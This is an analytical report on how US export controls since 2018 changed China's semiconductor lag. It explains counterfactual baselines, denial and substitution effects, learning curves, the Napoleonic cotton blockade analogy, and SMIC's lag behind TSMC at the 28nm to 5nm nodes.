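# Estimating how US export controls changed China's chip technology gap

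## The controls, the chip gap and what a counterfactual is

Semiconductor export controls are government rules that require companies to get a licence before sending certain chips, chipmaking machines, software or know-how to another country. The United States has had such rules for decades. Since 2018 it has tightened them sharply against China and persuaded the Netherlands and Japan, home to several of the main makers of chipmaking machines, to restrict their own exports. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the aims as sustaining the American lead in advanced chips and slowing China's development of competing ones.

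Chinese chipmakers trailed the industry's leaders before 2018 and still do, so today's gap alone does not show how much the controls contributed to it. To estimate their effect, an analyst has to compare today's gap with the one that would exist if China's industry had developed without the controls. Economists call this hypothetical case a counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, and estimates of it differ widely.

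### How a factory makes a chip

A chip carries billions of transistors, which are tiny electronic switches, and the wiring that connects them. Manufacturers slice a cylinder of very pure silicon into thin discs called wafers and build the circuits on each wafer layer by layer. For each layer, they deposit a film, print a pattern on it and etch away the unwanted material. They then cut the wafer into chips, which they package and test. A chip factory is called a fab, and a company that makes chips to other firms' designs is called a foundry. The leading foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). China's largest is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), whose customers include Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company.

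Lithography, the printing step in chipmaking, projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) compares the two kinds of lithography machine that matter most here. Immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and focus it more tightly with a thin layer of purified water between lens and wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes them.

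A fab without EUV can still print lines finer than a single DUV exposure allows. It splits the pattern for one layer into several coarser patterns and prints them in turn, a technique called multi-patterning. Each exposure has to line up with the one before, and each adds time, cost and another chance of a defect. The usual measure of the effect of these defects is yield, the share of chips that work. Small losses compound. If 30 extra steps each ruined one chip in a hundred, about a quarter of the output would be lost.

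A node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, named by a number of nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The number once corresponded to a physical dimension of the transistor but is now just a label, so two companies' "5nm" processes can differ. "5nm-class" means that a process is roughly comparable to the leader's 5nm generation. A ramp is the process of going from the first working chips to high-volume production at an economical cost, and a company can announce a chip long before it finishes the ramp.

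### The controls from 2018 to 2026

The present phase began in 2018, when the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. American officials looked for a way to block the sale, but their rules covered a foreign product only if American components made up more than 25% of its value, and a Commerce Department audit put the machine below that threshold. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, they then lobbied the Dutch government at every level up to the prime minister. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch did not renew it. Because China lost access to the machine through diplomacy, a study that dates the controls from published American rules will miss this restriction.

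The Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 affiliates to its Entity List, effective 16 May 2019, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). Suppliers then needed a licence, which was usually refused, to export American chips, software or technology to them. TSMC could still make many of Huawei's own designs in Taiwan until a rule of May 2020 extended the licence requirement to foreign foundries that used American-derived equipment to make them. Leiter (2020), in *Commerce Department’s New Export-Related Restrictions Inhibit Semiconductor Design*, notes that chips already in production had until 14 September 2020 to ship. After that, Huawei lost foreign manufacturing as well.

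The Commerce Department added SMIC to the list on 18 December 2020, on much narrower terms. Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70+ entities to Entity List, including many in China* explains that officials would presumptively refuse only items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10nm and below, including EUV technology, and would judge everything else case by case. On a press call reported by Export Compliance Daily (2020), one official called the measure "a forward-looking technology redline". SMIC was then working mainly at older nodes and had yet to reach those the measure targeted, so any harm would appear only later. Officials could still license exports to listed companies, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports that they approved over $100 billion worth to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021.

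In October 2022 the target widened from named companies to the whole country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists restrictions of three sorts:

- Chips: advanced processors for AI and supercomputing.
- Tools: equipment for fabs in China that make processors at 16nm or 14nm and below with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, or memory chips beyond set limits. Chinese-owned fabs faced a presumption of denial. Items for developing chipmaking machines in China also needed a licence.
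- Services: support by Americans for the development or production of chips at such fabs.

These rules left Dutch and Japanese machines as possible substitutes. In 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of technology, without naming China, according to *Balancing the Ledger* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Dutch restrictions on advanced DUV machines took effect in January 2024. ASML had already cancelled some licensed shipments at American request, according to Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*. Chinese firms had stockpiled before the restrictions began. Washington also wanted ASML to stop maintaining machines it had already sold, Fortune (2024) reported. The American and Dutch governments reached a handshake agreement to limit maintenance, but Fortune (2025) reported that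 the Dutch held back after the American election of November 2024.

Later American changes tightened some controls and loosened others. In October 2023 officials restricted chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2022 limits. In December 2024 they extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need, along with equipment for advanced packaging and some tools and techniques for multi-patterning. In 2025 they imposed licence requirements on chip-design software and Nvidia's H20 processor, then dropped the software requirement in July and approved H20 sales in August. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

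The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly concerns services. US controls previously allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries, because officials had held since 2009 that the export rules did not cover cloud computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces that history. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and makes it harder for foundries to show that a chip for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. The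 rule's main provisions do not cover chipmaking machines.

The MATCH Act was still a bill in early December 2026. It would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026) reported that supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill and that it would give allies 150 days to match American controls. The Netherlands opposed it, backed by Germany, France and three other EU states, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

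### The lag and the effect of the controls

The lag is the number of years between the leader reaching a capability and China reaching it. The effect of the controls is a difference between two lags at a stated date:

effect of the controls = observed lag − lag in the counterfactual

A positive result means that the controls widened the gap, and a negative one that they narrowed it.

Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, manufactured by SMIC, was the most advanced chip made in China when it launched in late 2025. Lee cites an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. If we treat that as an observed lag of three years, the effect of the controls depends on how far behind China would have been without them. If it would have been one year behind, the controls widened the gap by two years. If it would have been three years behind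 anyway, they had no effect. If Chinese firms, free to buy from abroad, would have let their own manufacturing slip to four years behind, the controls narrowed the gap by one year.

The fact that China is still years behind does not show how much the controls changed the gap, because we would also need to know how far behind it would have been without them. China's progress since 2022 is even less informative. The leader has advanced too, so Chinese progress alone does not give even the current lag, and an industry that advanced one generation under the controls might have advanced two without them, or none. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, the idea that the United States and its allies could significantly slow China was "a hypothesis—nothing more" at the end of 2023.

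Even the observed lag depends on how it is measured. China's lag is shorter when measured by the first working chip than by high-volume production at a good yield, and comparing China's first chip with the leader's mass production makes China look closer than it is. If China has not yet reached a capability, the lag is still growing, so the figure on any date is a minimum.

Leading chipmakers might also have progressed differently without the controls. Chris Miller, in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), argues that Western companies would probably have invested less if SMIC had become a large producer of advanced chips, because they would have expected it to drive down their profits. The gap could then have been smaller both because China advanced faster and because Western companies advanced more slowly.

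### Without which controls?

A counterfactual leaves out a stated set of controls and keeps everything else, so the answer depends on the set.

The broadest counterfactual removes every measure since 2018. SMIC gets its EUV machine, TSMC keeps making Huawei's chips, and Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best processors. Older American controls stay in place. China also still tries to build its own chip industry, because its national policy for making that industry a world leader dates from 2014. The measures since 2018 therefore cannot explain all of China's later drive for self-sufficiency.

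A narrower comparison removes only the EUV block. In this case SMIC receives an EUV machine in 2019, but American officials still put it on the Entity List in December 2020 and still restrict American engineers' support in October 2022. The analyst has to decide how many machines SMIC would have bought in the meantime and whether it could have kept them running. The estimated effect may be small even if EUV matters a great deal, because the controls overlap. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the observed lag is six years. Lifting only the EUV block cuts it to five and a half because the later rules still apply, and lifting only the later rules cuts it by the same amount because SMIC still has no EUV. Lifting both cuts it to three. The separate effects add up to one year but the joint effect is three, so an analyst can't get the programme's total effect by adding up estimates for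 single rules.

Another counterfactual removes only the latest rule and keeps all the other controls. In early December 2026, the November rule had been in force for barely two weeks, so its effect on China's manufacturing lag must have been close to zero. That answer is correct, but it doesn't measure the effect of the other seven years of controls.

None of these comparisons matches what happens when a government lifts an existing control. Years of US restrictions had changed what the Chinese government wanted by the time Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. Beijing objected, and none of the chips had been sold by mid-May 2026, Brookings reported.

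### Working or backfiring

Miller holds that the controls on chipmaking tools are working. Without them, he argues, SMIC would have had its first EUV machine in 2019, would probably have bought many more with growing state support, and would have become a close second to TSMC in advanced manufacturing. The 2018 licence strongly supports the first claim, but the later ones rest on his judgement of what SMIC would have done with the machines. He also points to Huawei's expected output of only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but that is output under the controls and cannot by itself show their effect.

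Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell take the opposing view in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. They argue that the controls have mainly sped up China's adoption of its own equipment and chips, because the threat of being cut off gave Chinese buyers a reason to choose domestic suppliers they had long avoided. Daniel Castro, president of a think tank partly funded by corporations, also calls the strategy counterproductive in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026).

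The two camps disagree less about the present than their labels suggest. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell accept that the controls have limited China's ability to make chips beyond 7nm in the near term, which is most of what Miller claims about manufacturing. They give more weight than Miller does to Chinese suppliers and the longer run. Wessner (2026) has since combined these views in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

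## How denying tools can slow an industry and also speed it up

An export control that denies a Chinese fab a foreign tool forces the fab to use worse equipment, but it also gives Chinese toolmakers a customer that previously had little reason to buy from them. Whether China's lag grows depends on the size of these two effects, what happens to the leading chipmakers, and when an analyst measures the lag.

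To put all of this into one equation, measure progress in frontier-years, where one frontier-year is the progress the leader would make in a year without the controls. The observed lag minus the lag in the counterfactual then splits into three terms:

effect of the controls = years lost to denial − years gained through substitution + years added by a faster leader

The denial effect is the progress China loses because it cannot buy a tool, chip or service. The substitution effect is the progress it gains because the controls push firms and the state to develop or buy domestic replacements. The last term is the controls' effect on the leader's progress, which also changes the gap. It is positive if the controls make the leader advance faster and negative if they slow it down.

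Only the total effect of denial and substitution has a definite value. Suppose a fab replaces a banned American etching machine with a Chinese one that works nearly as well. One analyst may record a small denial effect, while another records a large one offset by an almost equal gain from substitution, but both get the same total.

### What a fab loses

Export controls slow a chip industry most directly by denying it machines. A fab without EUV has to use multi-patterning instead, and a fab that cannot buy enough machines of any kind makes fewer wafers.

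Making fewer wafers also slows learning. Unit costs fall as a producer gains experience, which economists call learning by doing. They usually express the learning rate as the percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative output doubles. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated an average learning rate of 20% from quarterly data on seven generations of DRAM, the working memory in computers, between 1974 and 1992. Much of the saving comes from fewer defects. As much as 90% of output can be defective early in a chip's production, and experience can bring that below 10%. At a 20% learning rate, a fab with a tenth of its rival's cumulative output has about twice the unit cost.

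Fabs also learn from each other. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates learning at foundries, excluding memory, from the prices that chip designers paid for wafers between 2004 and 2019. The estimated learning rate is about 22%, but it drops to 4.5% under the assumption that a foundry learns only from its own output on the same process. A foundry learns about seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from a foreign one. But foreign foundries together make far more wafers, so a foundry can still learn more from them in total. If a foundry has made one million wafers on a new process and foreign foundries have made 20 million, these estimates imply that the foreign wafers add as much experience as 2.8 million of its own. Without that added experience, its unit costs would be about 60% higher.

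Goldberg and colleagues based these estimates on prices because they could not observe costs directly. Chinese foundries entered the market for 90nm wafers at lower prices than the Taiwanese and Japanese foundries that had started earlier, which the researchers attribute partly to foreign learning. Early subsidies could also explain the low entry prices. The researchers cannot rule that out for China, but latecomers in other countries also entered at lower prices.

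They suspect that chip designers, and suppliers such as ASML, carry much of this knowledge from one fab to another. If so, a ban on servicing would leave a fab's machines idle more often or printing less accurately, and would also cut its engineers off from people who had seen other fabs solve the same problems. Domestic engineers can't make up for that just by running the line for longer. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, costs fall because companies deliberately work to raise yields, and some of what they learn is specific to the place where they developed the process.

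Foreign partners matter most at the start. Goldberg and colleagues found that no country outside the United States had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Three South Korean conglomerates, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, formed 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985, and Taiwan's government ran its pilot plant in cooperation with the American company RCA. This history suggests that losing foreign partners is a serious setback. But none of the successful countries had to manage without them, so it can't show what an economy as large as China's could do alone.

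All these losses shrink if Chinese firms can still get controlled goods by stockpiling, buying through other countries, using gaps in the rules or smuggling. Such leakage was a problem for CoCom, the Cold War body through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that CoCom failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union and that the present controls are similarly porous. Leakage also weakens substitution, because a fab that can still get the foreign machine has less reason to try a Chinese one.

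### What domestic suppliers gain

Without the controls, a Chinese toolmaker has to persuade a fab to risk its yield on an unproven machine when the fab could buy a proven one. The controls prevent the fab from buying the proven machine. They also give the toolmaker better feedback from fabs, because it can't find most of a machine's faults until a customer runs wafers through it. Engineers who used to work with American or Japanese machines give especially useful feedback because they know how a good machine performs.

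How much export controls protect Chinese chip designers from foreign competition depends on how strict the controls are. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that a recent US policy change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Access to better foreign chips helps Chinese AI companies but hurts the Chinese chip designers competing for those companies' orders.

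State funding is the hardest gain to attribute to the controls. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that the controls led China to speed up its efforts significantly, but that China had long wanted to depend less on American technology. According to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, American officials tried to restrict processor exports in the early 2000s and talked of keeping China "two generations behind", which inspired China to try harder to build its own chip industry. Another CSIS report rejects the idea that American policy drives Chinese strategy. Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024) relays the report's analogy that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them and copy them as fast as it could. On that view, much of the spending would have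 happened without the controls, and only the spending they added belongs in the substitution term.

### The leader's speed

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the performance of Nvidia's best data-centre processors on 16-bit calculations, which are common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. A Chinese chip with an eighth of the leader's performance is three doublings behind, or about 4.3 years. Chinese designers also have to double performance every 1.43 years to keep that lag constant.

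The controls could either slow or speed up the technology leader. CSIS warns in *Balancing the Ledger* that lost Chinese sales leave American firms with less money for the next generation of technology. Miller argues that Western companies would probably have invested less if they had faced a larger SMIC, which suggests that the controls could speed up the leader.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. China starts four years behind the leader, which advances one frontier-year per year throughout. Without controls, China would advance at the same pace and stay four years behind. With controls, it advances only 0.6 frontier-years a year for the first five years, while its fabs adjust, then 1.2 a year once domestic suppliers improve. The last column of the table assumes instead that China would have advanced 1.1 frontier-years a year without controls.

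| Year | Lag with controls | Effect if China would have kept pace | Effect if China would have covered 1.1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | +2 | +2.5 |
| 10 | 5 | +1 | +2 |
| 15 | 4 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 20 | 3 | −1 | +1 |
| 30 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

If China would have kept pace without the controls, they have set it back two years by year 5. It then recovers 0.2 years annually, so the effect reaches zero at year 15, and after that China is ahead of where it would have been. With the faster baseline, the controls have set China back 2.5 years by year 5 and it recovers only 0.1 years annually, so the effect reaches zero at year 30. With a slower baseline of 0.9 years of progress per year, the effect reaches zero at year 10. If China would have made 1.2 or more years of progress per year without the controls, it never makes up the loss.

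A claim about the effect of the controls needs both a date and a baseline. Two analysts who agree on every fact about Chinese chipmaking could still disagree at year 20 about whether the controls had widened the gap by a year or narrowed it by a year, because they used different baselines. Analysts who share a baseline could also disagree if one measured the effect at year 5 and the other at year 20.

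A change in the leader's speed affects the lag only after a delay. Suppose the controls slow the leader by 5% and China's path stays the same. At year 5 the effect is still +2, because China has only reached capabilities that the leader already had when the controls began. Later, the leader's slowdown shortens the lag, so the crossover comes just before year 13 instead of at year 15.

Even if the effect is zero at year 15, China would have spent the years before that further behind than it would have been without the controls. A government that mainly wanted to limit Chinese capabilities for a decade might consider that a success. The October 2022 rules were only four years old in late 2026. If the real slow phase is as long as the one in the example, data from those years would look the same whether or not a speed-up follows.

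### Why a speed-up might follow

The theory of directed technical change, which Daron Acemoglu developed to explain where inventors put their effort, gives one reason to expect a later speed-up. According to Hanlon's 2013 draft of *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, the theory predicts that if two inputs can replace each other well enough and one becomes scarce, inventors will work on getting more out of the other. In the published version, Hanlon (2015) tested this on the British cotton industry, which lost much of its American cotton during the US Civil War and had to use lower-quality Indian cotton. Inventors responded with new technologies suited to the Indian fibre. In chipmaking, the theory would predict more Chinese research on immersion DUV and multi-patterning wherever these can stand in for EUV.

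Inventors can also respond when an input is hard to replace. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) studied China's 2010 restrictions on rare earth exports. Industries that relied more on rare earths increased their related innovation and exports, compared with less exposed industries. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, they add that China's own industries gained nothing from their cheap supply. However, companies facing the rare earth restrictions could still buy everything else, while a Chinese fab has to replace many complex machines at once. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence from China in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*. They found that Chinese firms spent more on research and patented more after a 2007 US rule restricted their imports.

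But redirecting research does not necessarily speed it up. Engineers who spend five years getting more out of immersion DUV machines can't spend those years on other work. The controls can narrow the gap only if they increase the total research effort or steer it towards something more productive than companies would have chosen for themselves.

According to the infant-industry argument, companies might choose badly without protection. A new producer has high costs because it lacks experience, and it can't gain experience while a cheaper foreign rival takes its customers. It may also hesitate to fund its early losses if neighbouring companies will benefit from what it learns. Temporary protection could get the industry through that stage. The argument is hard to test because governments choose which industries to protect and usually protect them nationwide, which leaves no comparison group.

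### Cotton spinning under Napoleon's blockade

Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found an exception in Napoleonic France. Britain mechanised cotton spinning first, and until 1843 it banned exports of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers. French entrepreneurs obtained blueprints and recruited some British engineers, but they lacked the practical knowledge that comes from running the machines. Juhász's 2015 draft cites estimates that in 1790 France had 900 spinning jennies, an early spinning machine, while Britain had 18,000. This pre-Napoleonic period resembles tool controls without any protection, because British spinners could still sell yarn in France while French spinners struggled to get machines.

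In 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the Continent. He could enforce the ban much better in the north than in the south, and smugglers brought them into France by roundabout routes. The journey from London to northern France became much longer and more expensive, while the journey to the south changed far less. Regions therefore received different amounts of protection for reasons unrelated to their cotton industries.

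Juhász used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the growth of spinning capacity between 1803 and 1812 in departments (French administrative districts) where trade costs rose more with its growth in departments where they rose less. Capacity in the French Empire grew from 380,000 to about 1.4 million spindles, and it grew much more in the regions that higher trade costs protected. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the increase in trade costs added about as many spindles per person as the average department had in 1812. Wool and leather, which France traded less with Britain, showed no such pattern.

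The gains outlasted the blockade. According to the draft, each extra spindle that protection gave a department in 1812 led to two or three in 1840 and five or six in 1887. France also went from being a net importer of cotton goods to a net exporter. The protected regions had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth century.

The study shows that a blockade can protect an industry even when smugglers get through it, because smuggling raised the price of British yarn. It also shows that producers can keep their gains after protection ends. It is weaker evidence about the technology lag, because Juhász found that protection increased how much the French spun but had no effect on the share of newer machines in use. Comparing regions also cannot show how much France gained as a whole, since part of the growth in the north may have displaced production in the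 south.

Juhász warns against using her result to argue for protection today. In an interview in *Testing the infant-industry argument* (Smith 2018), she pointed out that multinational companies can now move technology and people around the world much more easily, so countries may reach the frontier faster. This supports assuming a faster baseline for China. If foreign companies would have brought in much of the missing knowledge, the controls have set China back further and the crossover comes later.

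### Why it might not

Scale is one obstacle to a speed-up. A spinning jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, so many new firms could enter, whereas Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new fab at around $20 billion. A fab needs high volume to recover that investment and to learn, and a toolmaker that can sell only to a few Chinese fabs learns from fewer machines than a rival that sells worldwide. China's large home market eases this problem more for ordinary chips and tools than for EUV machines, which few fabs would ever buy.

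A country that has to rebuild its supply chain also spends years of its engineers' time re-creating machines that others already sell. This makes the country more self-sufficient, but its chips are no better than those the imported machines would have made. Competition among domestic suppliers can make this worse. If four Chinese toolmakers split a market equally and learn nothing from each other, each has a quarter of the total experience. At a 20% learning rate, their unit costs are about 56% higher than a single supplier's would be.

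Meanwhile the frontier moves, so it matters whether experience with one generation of chips helps with the next. If it does, a fab stuck at 7nm is still preparing for 5nm; otherwise, each new node puts the fab back near the start of the learning curve. Irwin and Klenow found only weak carry-over in DRAM, marginally significant in two of the seven generations. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found it "pervasive" in EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power. Goldberg and colleagues also found that foundries learn across processes, and their evidence is closer to SMIC's situation because it covers the kinds of chips that foundries make. But their data stop in 2019, so they cannot show whether a fab still learns as much from its older nodes when it has to make the next one without EUV.

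### What would tell them apart

Chinese companies would continue to produce better chips under either account, so a new chip doesn't show which is right. It is more useful to compare how long China and the leader each took to get from one milestone to the next. If TSMC took two years to go from high-volume production at one node to high-volume production at the next, and SMIC took three, China's lag grew by a year. In a lasting speed-up, China's intervals would be shorter than the leader's for several nodes in a row. The speed-up would also have to continue in fabs that rely on Chinese tools, because a fab can reach a milestone with stockpiled foreign machines.

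Costs and yields would give an earlier sign of whether the infant-industry argument is right. If it is, yields on Chinese tools should keep rising with output, and each new node should start at a higher yield than the last one did. If experience does not carry over between nodes, yields will improve within a node and fall back at the next one.

Sales to customers who can choose freely would show whether protected suppliers have become competitive. French cotton exports grew after the blockade, which is evidence of this kind. For China, similar evidence would be foreign fabs buying Chinese tools, or Chinese fabs choosing them for production over foreign machines they can still buy. Political pressure can make Chinese fabs' choices less informative. Beijing objected to the H200, for example, so the lack of H200 sales in China is weak evidence of how good domestic chips were.

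## Baselines drawn from past progress and from chipmakers that faced no controls

A baseline for SMIC can come from its own record before the controls or from chipmakers elsewhere that faced no export controls. The simplest estimate subtracts SMIC's lag before the controls from its lag afterward and attributes the whole difference to the controls. This estimate is wrong if the lag was already growing or shrinking. Extrapolation accounts for the earlier trend by continuing it, but assumes that nothing but the controls would have changed it. Comparing SMIC with other chipmakers accounts for changes that affected the whole industry, such as the rising difficulty of each new node, but only if those chipmakers resemble SMIC.

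### SMIC's lag at four nodes

The table below dates a company's first production of a node to the earliest quarter with evidence of commercial output, whatever the volume or yield.

TSMC (2011) announced on 24 October 2011 that it was shipping 28nm production wafers. It told investors that its first volume shipments at 16nm, its equivalent of other companies' 14nm, came in the third quarter of 2015. TSMC's 2020 annual report dates 7nm volume production to April 2018, and a statement to its shareholders puts 5nm in the second quarter of 2020.

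SMIC booked its first, minor 28nm revenue in the third quarter of 2015 (SMIC, 2016). *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips* (Shilov, 2019) quotes SMIC's chief executives as expecting the first 14nm revenue in the fourth quarter of 2019. TechInsights, an outside company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found SMIC's 7nm process in a Bitcoin-mining chip. SMIC had been making that chip since at least July 2021, according to Stratfor's *China* (2022), citing Bloomberg. SMIC uses its newest process, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030 chips in the phones that Huawei launched in late 2025.

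| Node | TSMC | SMIC | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | Q4 2011 | Q3 2015 | 3.75 |
| 14/16nm | Q3 2015 | Q4 2019 | 4.25 |
| 7nm | Q2 2018 | Q3 2021 | 3.25 |
| 5nm-class, if N+3 counts | Q2 2020 | Q4 2025 | 5.5 |
| 5nm-class, if N+3 does not count | Q2 2020 | not by Q4 2026 | at least 6.5 |

TSMC's dates mark volume production, while SMIC's first 28nm sales were minor and the mining chip was a niche product. SMIC's lags in volume production are therefore probably longer than the gaps between these dates.

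Analysts disagree about whether N+3 belongs to the 5nm class. Design & Reuse's *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV* (2025) says it does. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found it significantly less scaled than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) measured N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for N6, TSMC's refined 7nm process. It estimates that SMIC's next process could reach 137.8 million, which would match TSMC's 5nm. These measurements support treating the 5nm-class lag as still growing. Huawei's next phone chip will not end the lag, because it stacks layers of 7nm-class silicon instead of using a finer node, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*.

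TSMC's N6 and 5nm processes both reached volume production in 2020, so SMIC's N+3 was five to six years behind its TSMC equivalent whether it is classed as a 6nm or a 5nm process. The classification matters only for whether SMIC has already reached 5nm. The Kirin 9030 Pro's performance lag is shorter, at three years, because Huawei's design performs better than SMIC's process would suggest.

### How another rule changes the lags

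The 28nm lag could be from 3 to 5.25 years. SMIC (2014) announced that it had made Qualcomm phone processors at 28nm in December 2014, which would cut the lag to 3 years. According to SMIC (2016), a more advanced version of the process was ready only in February 2016, which would raise the lag to 4.25 years.

The longest lag estimate comes from comparing when 28nm first reached 10% of each company's revenue. TSMC (2012) reported that 28nm shipments more than doubled in the third quarter of 2012 and reached 13% of wafer revenue, so the share must have passed 10% in that quarter. SMIC's share rose from 5% to 11.3% during 2017, which puts the lag at about 5.25 years. SMIC had aimed for a double-digit share by the end of 2016 and missed by a year, before any of the recent controls. If a Chinese chipmaker missed a target after 2020, that is therefore weak evidence that the controls delayed it.

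At 7nm, the choice of rule even determines whether SMIC appears to be catching up or falling behind. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* describes the mining chip as a possible step towards a "true 7nm process" with scaled-down logic and memory. Its follow-up, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, found many similarities with TSMC's 7nm, which supports counting the chip. An analyst who requires a complex processor would instead count the Kirin 9000s, the phone chip that SMIC made for Huawei in late 2023 on its next process, N+2. That would put SMIC about 5.5 years behind TSMC, which started 7nm in April 2018. Between 14nm and 7nm, SMIC's lag shrank by a year if the mining chip counts, but grew by more than a year if the phone chip is used instead.

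### What SMIC's own record implies

SMIC's lag averaged four years at 28nm and 14nm. If the lag had stayed at four years, SMIC would have reached 7nm in the second quarter of 2022 and 5nm in the second quarter of 2024. It made the mining chip nine months before that 7nm date, so a before-and-after comparison gives an effect of −0.75 years at 7nm. At 5nm, the effect is +1.5 years if N+3 counts as 5nm and at least +2.5 years if it doesn't. Averaging the two nodes would hide that SMIC did better than the baseline at 7nm and worse at 5nm.

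The 7nm result mostly predates the controls on SMIC. In December 2020, days before the Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List, Chinese media circulated a resignation letter that they attributed to its co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song. According to a translation in Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, the letter said that SMIC had finished developing 7nm and would begin risk production, the trial runs before volume output, the following April. SMIC already could not get EUV, but TSMC's first 7nm process did not use it. The 7nm lag is therefore closer to a pre-control measurement than a post-control one. Holding the lag at its 7nm value of 3.25 years gives an effect at 5nm of +2.25 years, or at least +3.25 if N+3 does not count.

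Some analysts would expect the lag to have kept shrinking without the controls. It had shrunk by a year between 14nm and 7nm, and shrinking by another year would have brought SMIC to 5nm in the third quarter of 2022. But that was the only time the lag shrank before the controls, and it may reflect SMIC's appointment of Liang in 2017 rather than a rate of progress that SMIC could repeat. Between 28nm and 14nm, the lag grew by half a year. If it had kept growing by half a year at each node after 14nm, it would have been 5.25 years at 5nm, and the controls would explain only three months of the lag at N+3.

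| Baseline | Lag at 5nm without the controls | Effect if N+3 counts | Effect in late 2026 if N+3 does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag stays at its 28nm–14nm average | 4 | +1.5 | at least +2.5 |
| Lag stays at its 7nm value | 3.25 | +2.25 | at least +3.25 |
| Lag shrinks by a year per node | 2.25 | +3.25 | at least +4.25 |
| Lag grows by half a year per node | 5.25 | +0.25 | at least +1.25 |
| SMIC matches Samsung's 2019 schedule | about 1 | about +4.5 | at least about +5.5 |
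| SMIC gives up, like GlobalFoundries and UMC | at least 6.5 | −1 or lower | 0 so far |

### Followers that could buy any tool

The last two rows come from other chipmakers, and they differ far more than the rows based on SMIC's own record. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, and UMC, a Taiwanese one, could both have bought EUV machines, but SemiMedia reported that both had shelved their 7nm development by 2019. Such exits are common. ExtremeTech's *Chinese Foundry SMIC Begins 14nm Production* (2019) counted 28 companies that had made 180nm chips when those were the most advanced, about twenty years earlier, but only three building 7nm chips: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

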